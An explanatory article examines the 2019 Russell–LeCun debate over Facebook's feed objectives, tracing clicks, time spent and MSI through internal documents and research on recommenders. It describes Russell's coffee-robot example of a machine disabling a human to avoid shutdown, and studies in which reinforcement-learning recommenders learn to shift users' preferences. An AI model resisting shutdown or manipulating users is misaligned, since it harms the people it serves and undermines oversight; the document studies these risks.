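# Russell and LeCun on Engagement-Maximizing Feeds as a Case of AI Misalignment (2019)

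## What Russell and LeCun said about Facebook's feed

In late September 2019, a group of well-known AI researchers argued in the comments under a public Facebook post about whether advanced AI could endanger humanity. Part of the argument was about the software that fills Facebook's own feed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, cited social media systems that maximize clicks as machines already running with the wrong goal. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that Facebook had dropped that goal years earlier. Russell answered that this proved the point. Most arguments about AI with bad goals concern machines that nobody has built yet, but this one concerned a product with billions of users and a change of goal that outsiders can partly check.

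Russell co-wrote the most widely used textbook on AI with Peter Norvig, and in 2019 he published a book for general readers about keeping control of intelligent machines. LeCun was also a professor at New York University and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on deep neural networks. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, also took part in the thread and often mediated. LeCun spoke about the feed as an insider, though his job was research. He has since left the company (now Meta), and *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs.

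### The terms, in one small feed

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, such as the posts in a feed. Its objective is the quantity that its engineers train or tune it to maximize. Suppose the objective is click-through, meaning clicks on the items shown, and the system has two posts it could put at the top of a user's feed. It estimates a 12 percent chance that the user will click on a teaser about how badly some actor has aged, and a 5 percent chance for a cousin's long note about a new job, so it puts the teaser on top. Over a thousand such visits, if the estimates are right, the teaser gets about 120 clicks, and the note would have gotten about 50 in its place.

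Suppose the user clicks the teaser, finds nothing of interest, and would say if asked that the cousin's note was better to see. The click was a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what the user or the designers wanted. Misalignment is the gap between the objective a system pursues and what the people it affects want or would endorse. Nothing in this invented feed has malfunctioned, and a more accurate click predictor would only put the teaser on top more reliably. The engineers could switch to a broader measure of engagement, meaning measured activity such as comments, shares, reactions and viewing time. That would change which posts rank highest, but the new measure would still be a proxy.

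Russell calls the general recipe the "standard model". People write down an objective, assume that it is complete and correct, and build a machine to optimize it. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he points out that the recipe is used well beyond AI: control engineers minimize a cost function, statisticians minimize a loss function, and economists design policies to maximize welfare or profit. The book already used social media as its warning case, calling it a result of "optimizing the wrong objective on a global scale with fairly unintelligent algorithms".

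Russell calls an objective "fixed" when the machine, while it runs, treats it as settled and looks for no evidence that people might want something else. An engineer can replace a feed's objective on any working day, but by this standard a company that swaps one objective for another is still within the standard model. Russell sets out the alternative most clearly in *If We Succeed* (2022), where the machine starts out unsure what people want, keeps learning about it from their choices and commands, and has a reason to let them switch it off because of that uncertainty.

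### How a coffee robot led to the feed

The thread began when LeCun posted a link to *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an opinion piece he and Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, had published in Scientific American on 26 September 2019. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Humans got that drive from evolution, they said, but AI did not evolve, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals we set, and fear of a takeover distracts from likelier harms such as weapons and lost jobs. A commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that staying switched on and gaining power help with almost any goal, so a capable machine would seek them even without a drive to dominate, which researchers call instrumental convergence. Russell illustrated the objection with a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human might switch it off, and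 the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best solution includes pressing the button. LeCun replied that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent, super-powerful machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms, and compared this to building cars without brakes. By this point they were mainly arguing about whether competent designers would put a bad objective into a powerful machine. A real example would help Russell's case a lot, and Facebook's feed was readily available as one.

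Anyone quoting the thread now must rely mostly on a copy. Ben Pace reposted it on LessWrong, a forum that covers AI risk among other topics, as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (Pace, 2019). He improved the formatting, fixed some typos and offered to make changes for anyone quoted, so the text is lightly edited. A second copy, Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*, has the same wording for Russell's and LeCun's comments about Facebook. It includes some comments that Pace left out, which suggests that its maker also worked from the original. But it omits Francesca Rossi's question, which prompted the discussion of feeds, so Pace's copy is better for that part.

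LeCun's "about 2 years ago" refers to roughly autumn 2017. Neither copy of the thread dates the comments, but those in the repost must have been written between about 27 September and 4 October 2019. The thread can't be older than the op-ed, and PennNETS (2019), an account at the University of Pennsylvania, retweeted LeCun's announcement of the op-ed on 27 September. Parlons Futur places the debate at the end of September, and GreaterWrong (2019), a mirror of LessWrong, lists the repost under 4 October. The press took little interest in the argument about the feed. The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019), which appeared on 10 October and credited Pace, retold the coffee robot example but didn't mention the feed.

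### The exchange

Rossi, another AI researcher, thought nobody would give a machine the goal of fetching coffee and the power to kill without also giving it priorities that ruled out killing. "Why would we build machines that are not aligned to our values?" Rossi asked. Rossi granted that aligning them was still a research problem, but wanted it considered from the start. Richard Mallah, another commenter, answered that there are too many caveats to write them all into an objective, and that people have strong reasons to make money from AI before it is safe enough.

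Russell answered, "That's what we are doing, all the time", and gave three examples. The first was click-through maximization in social media. The second was photo labelling, where Russell cited Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer. Google's software had labelled Alciné and a friend as gorillas. The objective was to minimize the total number of errors, which treats every wrong label the same, so this insult counted no more than confusing two breeds of dog. The third, which Russell credited to the inventor Danny Hillis, was the fossil fuel company, treated as a machine for maximizing profit. Russell saw no hope of working out the right values in advance and then installing them, and concluded, "We need to change the way we do AI."

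One of Russell's examples, an oil company, isn't an AI system in any ordinary sense, and LeCun objected to this directly. He wrote that the problems Russell described "have nothing to do with AI per se" and belong to law, economics, policy and ethics, where societies have spent millennia designing objectives for powerful bodies such as corporations. He said these problems call for "a mechanism through which objectives can be changed quickly when issues surface". His example was his own employer, Facebook, which he said "stopped maximizing clickthroughs several years ago" and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before he wrote. He added that Facebook had also acted against clickbait and had favoured what friends share over what publishers push out directly.

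LeCun agreed that designing objectives is hard and expected mistakes, as with early jetliners that lost their wings. But he was optimistic because he thought machines would be easier to correct than people, since engineers can change machines directly. He added that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such".

After some back and forth between LeCun and Bengio, Russell returned to the Facebook remark and wrote that it "makes my point for me". He said Facebook had stopped the practice because "it was the wrong objective function." He argued that the platform was not super-smart but was super-powerful, because billions of people spent hours a day on it. Facebook had still given it the wrong objective, which Russell took as proof of his point ("QED").

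Russell paraphrased LeCun a bit loosely. In his version, LeCun had said that only "extremely stupid" people would give a super-powerful machine the wrong objective. Russell got the adverb wrong, which is trivial, but the other differences matter more. LeCun's sentence was about a machine both super-intelligent and super-powerful, with open-ended objectives and no safeguards. Facebook's feed is plainly a counterexample to Russell's version, but less plainly to LeCun's, since Russell himself conceded that the platform wasn't very smart.

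Along with the "QED", Russell wrote that Facebook had fortunately been able to reset the objective, but that "one has to assume it's still optimizing a fixed objective", a guess that he worded as one. He added that "we cannot switch it off" because the feed operates inside a corporation that is itself built to maximize profit.

Russell then described externalities, which economists define as harms to people outside a transaction, as the things an objective leaves out and its pursuit damages. A government can measure and tax air pollution, but putting a price on changes to what people believe and prefer is much harder. Russell therefore advised against using reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to maximize reward over a sequence of actions) with a fixed objective in systems that deal with people, because such a system "will learn how to manipulate the human". He cited the oil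 companies again to dispute the claim that someone has to design an existential threat on purpose, since nobody created the corporation in order to wreck the climate.

LeCun replied that essentially no AI system of the day was autonomous. Engineers train a system in advance to optimize an objective, he wrote, and it then carries out its task "with no regards to the objective", so it cannot depart from its original behaviour. He called Facebook's story "unremarkable". He argued that any society runs on incentives that are proxies for what it really wants, and that people correct bad side effects when they appear, often by removing the money that rewarded the bad behaviour, as with clickbait.

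He then offered a list of things the two of them might agree on, numbered from zero:

- (0) Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives.
- (1) Objective functions must therefore be updatable.
- (2) People must update them whenever bad effects emerge.
- (3) There should be an easy way to train minor parts of an objective by simple interaction, much as one educates a child, without reprogramming.

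LeCun suggested that the disagreement was about the risk of someone inadvertently building a system with a bad objective that nobody could modify and enough power to threaten humanity. Russell does not reply to the list in either copy. Bengio spoke last, and worried about how much time people would have to react as such systems grow more powerful.

### What they agreed on and what stayed open

Russell and LeCun hardly disagreed about the facts. Both accepted that optimizing Facebook's feed for clicks and time spent had produced bad effects, and that the company had changed course because of them. Nobody in the thread defended the old objectives. LeCun described the change as ordinary maintenance, while Russell took it as an admission. The account rested entirely on LeCun's word. Russell accepted it immediately, which suited his argument, and no one asked for a document or a date.

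Three questions stayed in dispute. The first was whether Facebook had moved to the right objective or to another wrong one. LeCun listed some things the company now favoured or discouraged, but he did not say what the feed was maximizing in 2019, and Russell could only assume. Since 2018 Facebook had used "meaningful social interactions", a weighted count of comments, shares, reactions and likes.

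Russell asserted that a reinforcement learner would manipulate its users, but he gave no evidence in the thread that Facebook's feed was one or that it had manipulated anyone. LeCun never explicitly addressed manipulation. He came closest when he said that systems train first and then simply execute. That only partly answers Russell, because a feed could learn to manipulate users during training and then do so when it runs.

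In LeCun's list, people see harm and change the objective, and Facebook is a case where this worked. Russell could accept nearly all of that as history, but he objected that this approach depends on people being able to step in after the harm has appeared. He used the coffee robot to show that a stronger AI could have a reason to stop them.

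## Did Facebook replace the wrong objective?

LeCun was mostly right that Facebook had dropped clicks and time spent, but it replaced them with another measure of engagement. Facebook's own researchers were writing about the new measure's bad effects months before the thread. Outsiders can now check most of what LeCun said because Facebook announced many changes to its feed, former product manager Frances Haugen gave Congress a large set of internal documents in 2021, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg testified about time spent in 2026.

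How right LeCun was depends on what "objective" means inside a company. It can mean the ranking formula, which consists of the responses the recommender system predicts for each post and the weight it gives each one. It can also mean a team target, such as the minutes per user that managers ask engineers to reach by the end of the year. Or it can mean a launch test, the measures executives check before releasing a feed change to everyone. A company could stop asking teams to raise time spent but still keep viewing time in the ranking formula, or cancel a launch because minutes fell. LeCun said time spent had been a "criterion", a word that fits all three meanings.

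### From clicks to viewing time

El-Arini and Tang (2014), in *News Feed FYI*, explained that posts with teasing headlines got a lot of clicks, so Facebook showed them to more people and placed them higher in the feed. But when Facebook surveyed users, 80 percent of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide before clicking whether to read the article. Facebook therefore began to look at what users did after they clicked. If they came straight back, or if many clicked but few liked or commented, Facebook treated this as a sign that the article had disappointed them.

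Facebook didn't stop counting clicks, though. Nearly two years later, *More Articles You Want to Spend Time Viewing* (2016) described a ranking system that considered how likely a user was to click on an article and then spend time reading it. That August, Poynter (2016) reported, the company acted against headlines that left out crucial information to make people click. LeCun's claim about clicks is right if "maximizing" means pursuing them regardless of what they lead to. It's less clear that Facebook ever did only that. Facebook engineers Yu and Tas (2015) wrote in *Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories* that likes, comments and shares had historically been some of the main factors in ranking, so Russell and LeCun were probably both using "maximizing clickthroughs" as shorthand.

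Facebook added viewing time to the formula to capture interest that likes and comments missed. Yu and Tas pointed out that people may want to see news of a serious event without wanting to like it or comment on it. Their example was a user who reads a cousin's post about a trip, and the discussion under it, then moves on without clicking anything. Counting seconds would capture that interest, but a raw count would mislead, since ten seconds on a story can mean interest or a slow connection. The system therefore looked for stories a user spent much longer on than most others. The 2016 change also counted time spent on articles outside the feed, but only after the page had loaded and only within a threshold, so that long articles didn't rank higher just for being long.

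These were sensible fixes to known faults in a proxy. They also meant a post could now do well by holding people's attention, whatever those people thought of it afterwards.

### The 2018 switch

On 11 January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour what friends and family shared and show less from publishers and brands (Reuters, *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’*, 2018). This is recognizably the change LeCun described. Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. A few weeks later, he wrote that helping people connect was more important than "maximizing the time they spend on Facebook" (WGBH, 2018).

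Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook already used the numbers of reactions, comments and shares to decide how high a post appeared. He said it would add to these signals by predicting which posts people would want to interact over, so that it could also favour posts that sparked conversations.

Facebook also had a commercial reason, which Zuckerberg partly acknowledged when he wrote in the same statement that time people spent interacting in the feed was more profitable than time they spent passively watching video. The more urgent reason became public in 2021, when Hagey and Horwitz reported on internal documents in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Managers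 feared that users might eventually leave. One data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams had "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they suspected that professional video was crowding out posts from ordinary people.

Russell was only partly right that Facebook changed course because it had the wrong objective function. Zuckerberg cited research that passive viewing was bad for people, and some employees seem to have taken that seriously. But the old approach was also failing by the company's commercial measures.

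### How the points worked

Facebook called the new measure meaningful social interactions, or MSI. As Hagey and Horwitz describe it, employees assigned points to each kind of action. A like was worth 1. An emoji reaction, a reshare without added text or a reply to an invitation was worth 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. They multiplied the points for each action by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers, then added the results to get the post's score.

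Take two invented posts, one of wedding photos and one complaining about a new bike lane, and leave the multipliers out.

| Action | Points each | Wedding photos | Bike lane complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 400 likes = 400 | 60 likes = 60 |
| Angry reaction | 5 | none | 40 reactions = 200 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 10 comments = 300 | 30 comments = 900 |
| Total | | 700 | 1,160 |

The complaint wins easily, even though it drew only 130 actions and the photos drew 410. It would still score 960 if angry reactions counted for nothing, because most of its points come from comments, and a comment in a quarrel earns as much as one congratulating the couple. The multipliers could reverse the result. If the wedding guests were close friends and their actions counted 1.7 times as much, the photos would score 1,190. Facebook intended roughly this effect, since it wanted conversations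 between people who knew each other.

A feed has to choose posts before anyone reacts to them, so it relies on predicted reactions. If the ranking used the same weights, a 2 percent chance of a significant comment would add 0.6 points to a post's score, as much as a 60 percent chance of a like. Small differences in how likely a post is to start an argument would outweigh large differences in how many people enjoy it.

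Hagey and Horwitz describe the points as Facebook's measure of success and report that the company organized the feed to produce as much of this interaction as possible, so MSI was an objective in more than one sense.

### What Facebook's own staff found

By the company's measures, the change worked. In tests from August 2018, time spent had fallen, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Comments were still declining, but more slowly, and the number of daily users had mostly improved. According to one memo, users also benefited, because they found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

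Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many (Hagey and Horwitz give no figure) felt that the quality of their feeds had declined. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. He cited a BuzzFeed post about things that white people are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or fighting with each other about race. Peretti had an obvious interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of the year. But Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously and wrote that their approach was having "unhealthy side effects" on political posts, news and other public material.

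The most quoted finding comes from Poland. In an internal report of April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one party's social media team had gone from 50 percent negative posts to 80 percent, and that the team blamed the algorithm change. This is the party's own estimate, and a party that runs negative posts has reason to blame Facebook for them. The estimate would be weak evidence alone, but the researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India, and the Spanish parties admitted that harsh attacks on opponents got them the most engagement.

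A statistic from outside the company is weaker evidence. Constella Intelligence, a risk-protection firm, found that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics rose 43 percent in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. That period began before MSI did, and the Catalan crisis could explain much of the rise.

Facebook had chosen the measure to encourage talk between friends, but in all these cases publishers and politicians noticed what the feed rewarded and published more of it. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that it had hoped to bring people closer together, but that the platform had grown too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire.

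The April 2019 report predates the argument between Russell and LeCun by about five months. There is no sign in the thread that LeCun, who worked in research, knew of the report, and Russell couldn't have cited it.

### An attempt to repair the new objective

In another memo from April 2019, a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. Colleagues later found a more specific source of the problem, which they called downstream MSI. When selecting posts to show a user, the system gave each post credit for the comments and shares it was likely to get further along the chain of reshares. A post could therefore rank higher in someone's feed partly because strangers several reshares away were likely to argue about it.

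In early tests, reducing this credit for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other topics. She reported afterwards that he was open to testing the idea but didn't think the company could "go broad". "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," she wrote.

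That sentence is the clearest evidence of what Facebook's launch test was in 2020. Stepanov's team wanted to repair the ranking formula because MSI was rewarding the wrong posts, but Zuckerberg would accept a repair only if it barely lowered MSI. The obstacle was that he still wanted what MSI measured. Engineers knew how to make the change and had already made it for two categories.

Facebook kept adjusting MSI in smaller ways. In *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin list internal documents about removing bullying, engagement bait and excessive comments from the count, a test that reduced the influence of angry reactions, and a round of changes to the metric in 2020. This is the kind of maintenance LeCun had in mind, though at least on politics it did not happen as "quickly" as he hoped. Facebook did not announce until August 2021,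 more than two years after the April 2019 memos, that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content.

Facebook defended the 2018 change when the Journal's report appeared. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," spokesman Andy Stone wrote, adding that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is true, but the claim in the memos was narrower, that the ranking rewarded nastier posts and that publishers and political parties responded. In a longer statement to Fox Business (*Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*), the company cited research that engaging with friends and family on the platform is better for people's well-being than the alternative. That research supports the aim of MSI, but it doesn't show that MSI's points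 reflected that aim.

Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering in charge of feed ranking, was more candid. "Like any optimization, there's going to be some ways that it gets exploited," he told the Journal, and he said Facebook had a team to find and reduce them. He explained the 2021 change by saying that, for sensitive subjects like politics, the downsides of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits. His comments strongly support Russell's position, although LeCun could reply that Backstrom was describing a company that finds and corrects its mistakes.

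### Time spent in 2026

Zuckerberg has since confirmed LeCun's account of Facebook's time-spent goal. In a deposition that New Mexico prosecutors played to a jury in March 2026, he said that time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals" and that the company had focused on other metrics since "sometime during 2017" (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*). Zuckerberg was defending the company against claims that it had addicted children, so he had a motive to say that the goal was long gone. But LeCun had given nearly the same date in 2019, when he said "about 2 years ago" in an argument about something else.

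In a separate trial in Los Angeles, Mark Lanier, who represented a young woman suing over her use of Instagram and YouTube, showed jurors internal "milestones" in which the average user's daily time on Instagram rose from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. According to the Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026), Zuckerberg denied that these were attempts to maximize scrolling and called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the app valuable. He argued that people do more of what is useful to them, and that this differs from telling a team to make them spend more time. Lanier asked whether people might also do more of something because they are addicted to it. Zuckerberg agreed that this can be true but didn't think it applied to Instagram.

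It's hard to tell from the testimony whether the milestones were forecasts or, in effect, targets. They also concern Instagram, while LeCun was talking about Facebook. Still, a company that no longer cared about time spent would have little reason to plan for six more minutes per person per day.

Meta's statements to investors more clearly suggest that it still tracks engagement. Meta (2025) credited its recommendation systems with a 5 percent rise in time spent on Facebook in the third quarter of that year. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li said that time spent on Instagram had grown by double digits over a year, mostly because of better recommendations, and that time spent on Facebook video had grown 9 percent. She also said that the largest single improvement so far to the ranking of Reels, Meta's short videos, had raised the number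 of Instagram sessions by 0.15 percent. It brought particular gains in reshares and time spent, which she called "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching". Yu and Tas drew the same inference about viewing time in 2015.

Executives choose what to tell investors, so none of this proves that Meta uses time spent to decide which changes to release. But Li did tell investors that revenue depends on engaging people and on making money from that engagement. Meta also reports how many people use at least one of its apps each day, a figure that reached 3.64 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds users and revenue as AI costs climb*). This figure doesn't measure whether people were glad they used the apps.

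Li described one development that LeCun might cite in support of his position. Instagram users can now tune their recommendations by writing instructions in ordinary language, and Facebook has a similar feature called "Shape Your Feed". This comes close to the last item on LeCun's list, an easy way to train minor parts of an objective by simple interaction. But Meta's early figure of over 80 percent retention covers only people who opted in, and users can steer what they see without changing how the company measures success.

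LeCun's claim about time spent is strongest for team targets, where it closely matches Zuckerberg's testimony. It also fits the 2018 launch decision, when Facebook went ahead with a change it expected to reduce time spent, though MSI then became a launch test with its own problems. The claim is doubtful for the ranking formula. Facebook added viewing time in 2015, and Mosseri described the 2018 change as an addition, so the system may well have kept predicting how long people would look at a post after managers stopped asking for more minutes. Russell's guess that the feed was still optimizing a fixed objective was also good. Employees could and did change the points, but until they did, the system counted a 30-point comment as good whether it came from a friend or from someone in a fight.

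## Does a click-maximizing feed learn to change its users?

In *Human Compatible*, Russell argued that a click-maximizing algorithm does better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than to simply show people things they like to click. When a user's clicks are hard to predict, the feed often fills the top spot with something the user doesn't click. Russell thought that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so an algorithm that learned this would push people towards the extremes. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the results and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO.

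In the book, Russell made this claim about click-maximizing algorithms in general, but in the thread he limited it to those that use reinforcement learning. The narrower claim is easier to defend.

Critics of feeds often confuse three effects. A feed can serve items that people click but don't value, like the teaser about the ageing actor. It can also inform people, as when someone who has always liked woodworking discovers a woodworking channel and then clicks on every new video. Or it can cause a preference shift, a change in what the person wants, so that someone who used to scroll past angry political videos now looks for them. Russell was describing preference shift, which he said the system learns to cause because it brings in more clicks.

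### A feed that plans ahead

Myopic ranking means choosing each item for its immediate predicted response and ignoring its effect on what the user does later. To see what a system could gain by looking further ahead, suppose a user clicks moderate political items with probability 0.3 and extreme ones with probability 0.2. Once the user has seen three extreme items, their tastes change and the probability for extreme items rises to 0.6. The feed shows one item per round for ten rounds.

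| System | Rounds 1 to 3 | Rounds 4 to 10 | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic ranking | 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 | 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Planner | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 7 × 0.6 = 4.2 | 4.8 |

The myopic system never shows an extreme item, so it never changes the user. The planner gets 0.3 fewer clicks than the myopic system at the start and 2.1 more later. Its total has caught up by the fourth round and is ahead from the fifth. A reinforcement learner could find this strategy by trial and error without any concept of politics or minds. It would only need enough data to learn that sequences with three extreme items at the start tend to end with more clicks.

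If the only change is that the user clicks extreme items with probability 0.35 from the start, extreme items get the most expected clicks in every round, so the myopic system and the planner both show only extreme items. Each system earns 1.05 + 4.2 = 5.25 expected clicks and changes the user to the same degree, so someone who watched only the feed and the user could not tell which system was running.

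In a forum discussion of the video *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?*, a commenter asked whether training would still select a model that recommended so much extreme content if that content did not make people more predictable. The commenter guessed that it would, because extreme political content also gets clicks in the short term. If so, proof that a feed had radicalized people would be proof of harm, but not of the mechanism in Russell's book. A feed that recommended content that got fewer clicks now but led to more later would be better evidence of planning.

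The distinction may not matter much to users, but it affects how engineers can fix the feed. They can correct the myopic system by lowering the scores of extreme items. That might not be enough with a planner, which could still raise later clicks by changing users in other ways.

### Could Facebook's systems have learned this?

LeCun argued that AI systems only carry out what they learned in advance, which would rule out a feed that plans how to change its users, at least in 2019. He granted that some machines could come up with new strategies in games and simple simulations, but in the thread he called their learning methods "way too inefficient to be practical in the real world".

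One reader of *Human Compatible* accepted that a sophisticated enough system would do what Russell described, but was surprised by the claim that existing ones did. The reader argued that changing people is hard, and that any gain from it might be too small to distinguish from noise, or tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already want to click. The size of the change does matter for the invented user. If three extreme items raised the click probability only to 0.34, the planner would finish ten rounds with 2.98 expected clicks, slightly fewer than the myopic system. The argument about noise seems weaker, because Meta can measure tiny changes in how often people open Instagram and could presumably detect other small average changes in behaviour.

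Facebook was already using reinforcement learning on its users before the thread, though neither man mentioned it. When Facebook released Horizon, its reinforcement learning platform, to outside developers in 2018, it said it had used the software over the past year for notifications, among other things. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018) explained in *Horizon* how this worked for push notifications on people's phones. An older system had predicted how likely someone was to click on a notification or have a meaningful interaction because of it, and combined these predictions into a score. The score missed effects that appeared long after the decision whether to send the notification.

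The new model estimated the long-term reward from sending each notification and from dropping it, and sent the notification if the advantage of sending was large enough. It received a reward when the person was active on Facebook and a penalty for each notification, which kept the volume down. Engineers retrained it every day on data from people who had been exposed to its decisions. In a live test, it performed about as well as the old system at first, then better as it learned from data generated by its own decisions.

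This weakens LeCun's argument quite a lot. Engineers did train each day's model in advance, but the next day's model learned from how people had responded. Over weeks, this process could find strategies that no single model could look for. However, the software decided whether to send someone a notification, not which posts to show in the feed. Gauci and colleagues reported more activity and more meaningful interactions, but they didn't examine whether anyone's tastes had changed. Their published results are consistent with the model having succeeded either by leaving people alone when a notification would annoy them or by getting them into the habit of checking the app.

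A system that engineers intend to be myopic can also stop behaving that way. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between an incentive existing and training revealing it to the learner. If some users are easier to predict than others, a recommender can always score better by changing its users, so the incentive exists. It stays hidden if training gives the recommender no feedback on the later effects of its choices, but an apparently harmless change to the training procedure could reveal it.

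They tested this with a simple game in which a learner cooperates or defects in each round. Defecting earns half a point more immediately but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A myopic learner should always defect, and with ordinary training the learners almost always did. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations the learners now often cooperated, although each one's own training still counted only the immediate reward. Learners that happened to cooperate scored well because their earlier cooperation raised their later rewards, so the outer loop copied them.

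Something similar could happen when a company runs several versions of a feed for a few weeks and keeps the one with the most engagement. A version that happened to make its users easier to please would have an advantage, even if every version ranked items only for immediate engagement and no engineer had thought about changing users.

Krueger and colleagues also got cooperation without the outer loop. In three of five runs, a simple learner kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time because it credited the current move with points that the previous one had earned, and most of its cooperative moves came right after other cooperative moves. A feed that engineers retrain on its own logs might go wrong in the same way. If the feed had shown extreme items mainly to people whose tastes had already shifted, those items would look more popular in the logs than they were with everyone else.

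The researchers then built a toy news recommender in which seeing a story always raised a user's interest in similar stories. The outer loop made users' interests change faster and further than ordinary training did, but only when the recommender predicted clicks with more than 60 percent accuracy. Below that level, the outer loop led to less change than ordinary training. As a remedy, the researchers kept moving learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier choices. This worked well in the games but failed in the news recommender.

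### Simulated users

Russell later helped test the idea on simulated users. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) represented a user's tastes as a direction on a circle and measured engagement by how well an item matched that direction. The users all started with similar tastes, but after each set of recommendations their tastes could drift towards whatever they expected the feed to keep offering. The researchers also made users choose less randomly when their tastes pointed in certain directions, so a recommender could raise engagement by steering their tastes in those directions.

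They compared a myopic recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning and another trained the same way but penalized for shifting users' tastes too far. They scored the items users picked in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time (engagement) | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
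|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalized reinforcement learner got 31 percent more engagement than the myopic system by recommending items whose average value was zero by the users' original tastes. Training produced the same kind of planner that was written by hand in the invented example. The myopic system pushed users in the same direction, though much less, so myopic ranking does not fully protect them.

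The penalty worked, but it reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, below the myopic system's level. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but it is about 30 percent. Facebook in 2020 was unwilling to accept a material loss of meaningful social interactions to repair its feed, so it's hard to imagine it accepting a loss this large.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the main limit of their experiment is its setup, which they chose so that a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to manipulate. Real settings may differ. Their results show that standard training can find a manipulative strategy where one exists and increases reward. They don't show whether shifting real users' tastes would bring similar gains, and the paper says that the degree of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". Russell, a coauthor, had described the manipulation as a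 fact in his book three years earlier. Carroll and colleagues also noted that recommender systems had traditionally been myopic, which counts against the book's broad version of the claim, although training for long-term engagement was becoming more common.

CITRIS, a University of California research institute, was less careful when it publicized the paper. It said the study had revealed that certain recommender systems "try to manipulate" people's preferences, beliefs and mood, but the study used a simulation, which can't show that about any system in use.

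### Clicks that people don't value

The least dramatic of the three effects has the best evidence from real feeds. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed in a preregistered audit. Twitter's algorithm amplified emotional posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked.

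Milli and colleagues also explored ranking posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced angry and partisan content, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. Stated preferences are therefore an imperfect proxy too.

A Stanford-led team reached a similar result on the same platform, now called X. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), participants answered a questionnaire on 19 values, from humility to hedonism. The researchers then compared each person's answers with the values expressed in two feeds, one from accounts the person followed and one selected by X's algorithm. Posts from followed accounts reflected people's values,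 but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with them.

Replies seem to explain much of the gap. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), replies made up only 6.8 percent of interactions, but people often replied to posts that went against their values, and the algorithm appeared to give replies extra weight. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait". Bier said X had since multiplied their weight by 15 when the post came from a friend, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but published no data with the claim. Facebook tried much the same remedy in 2018, when it gave interactions between friends more points.

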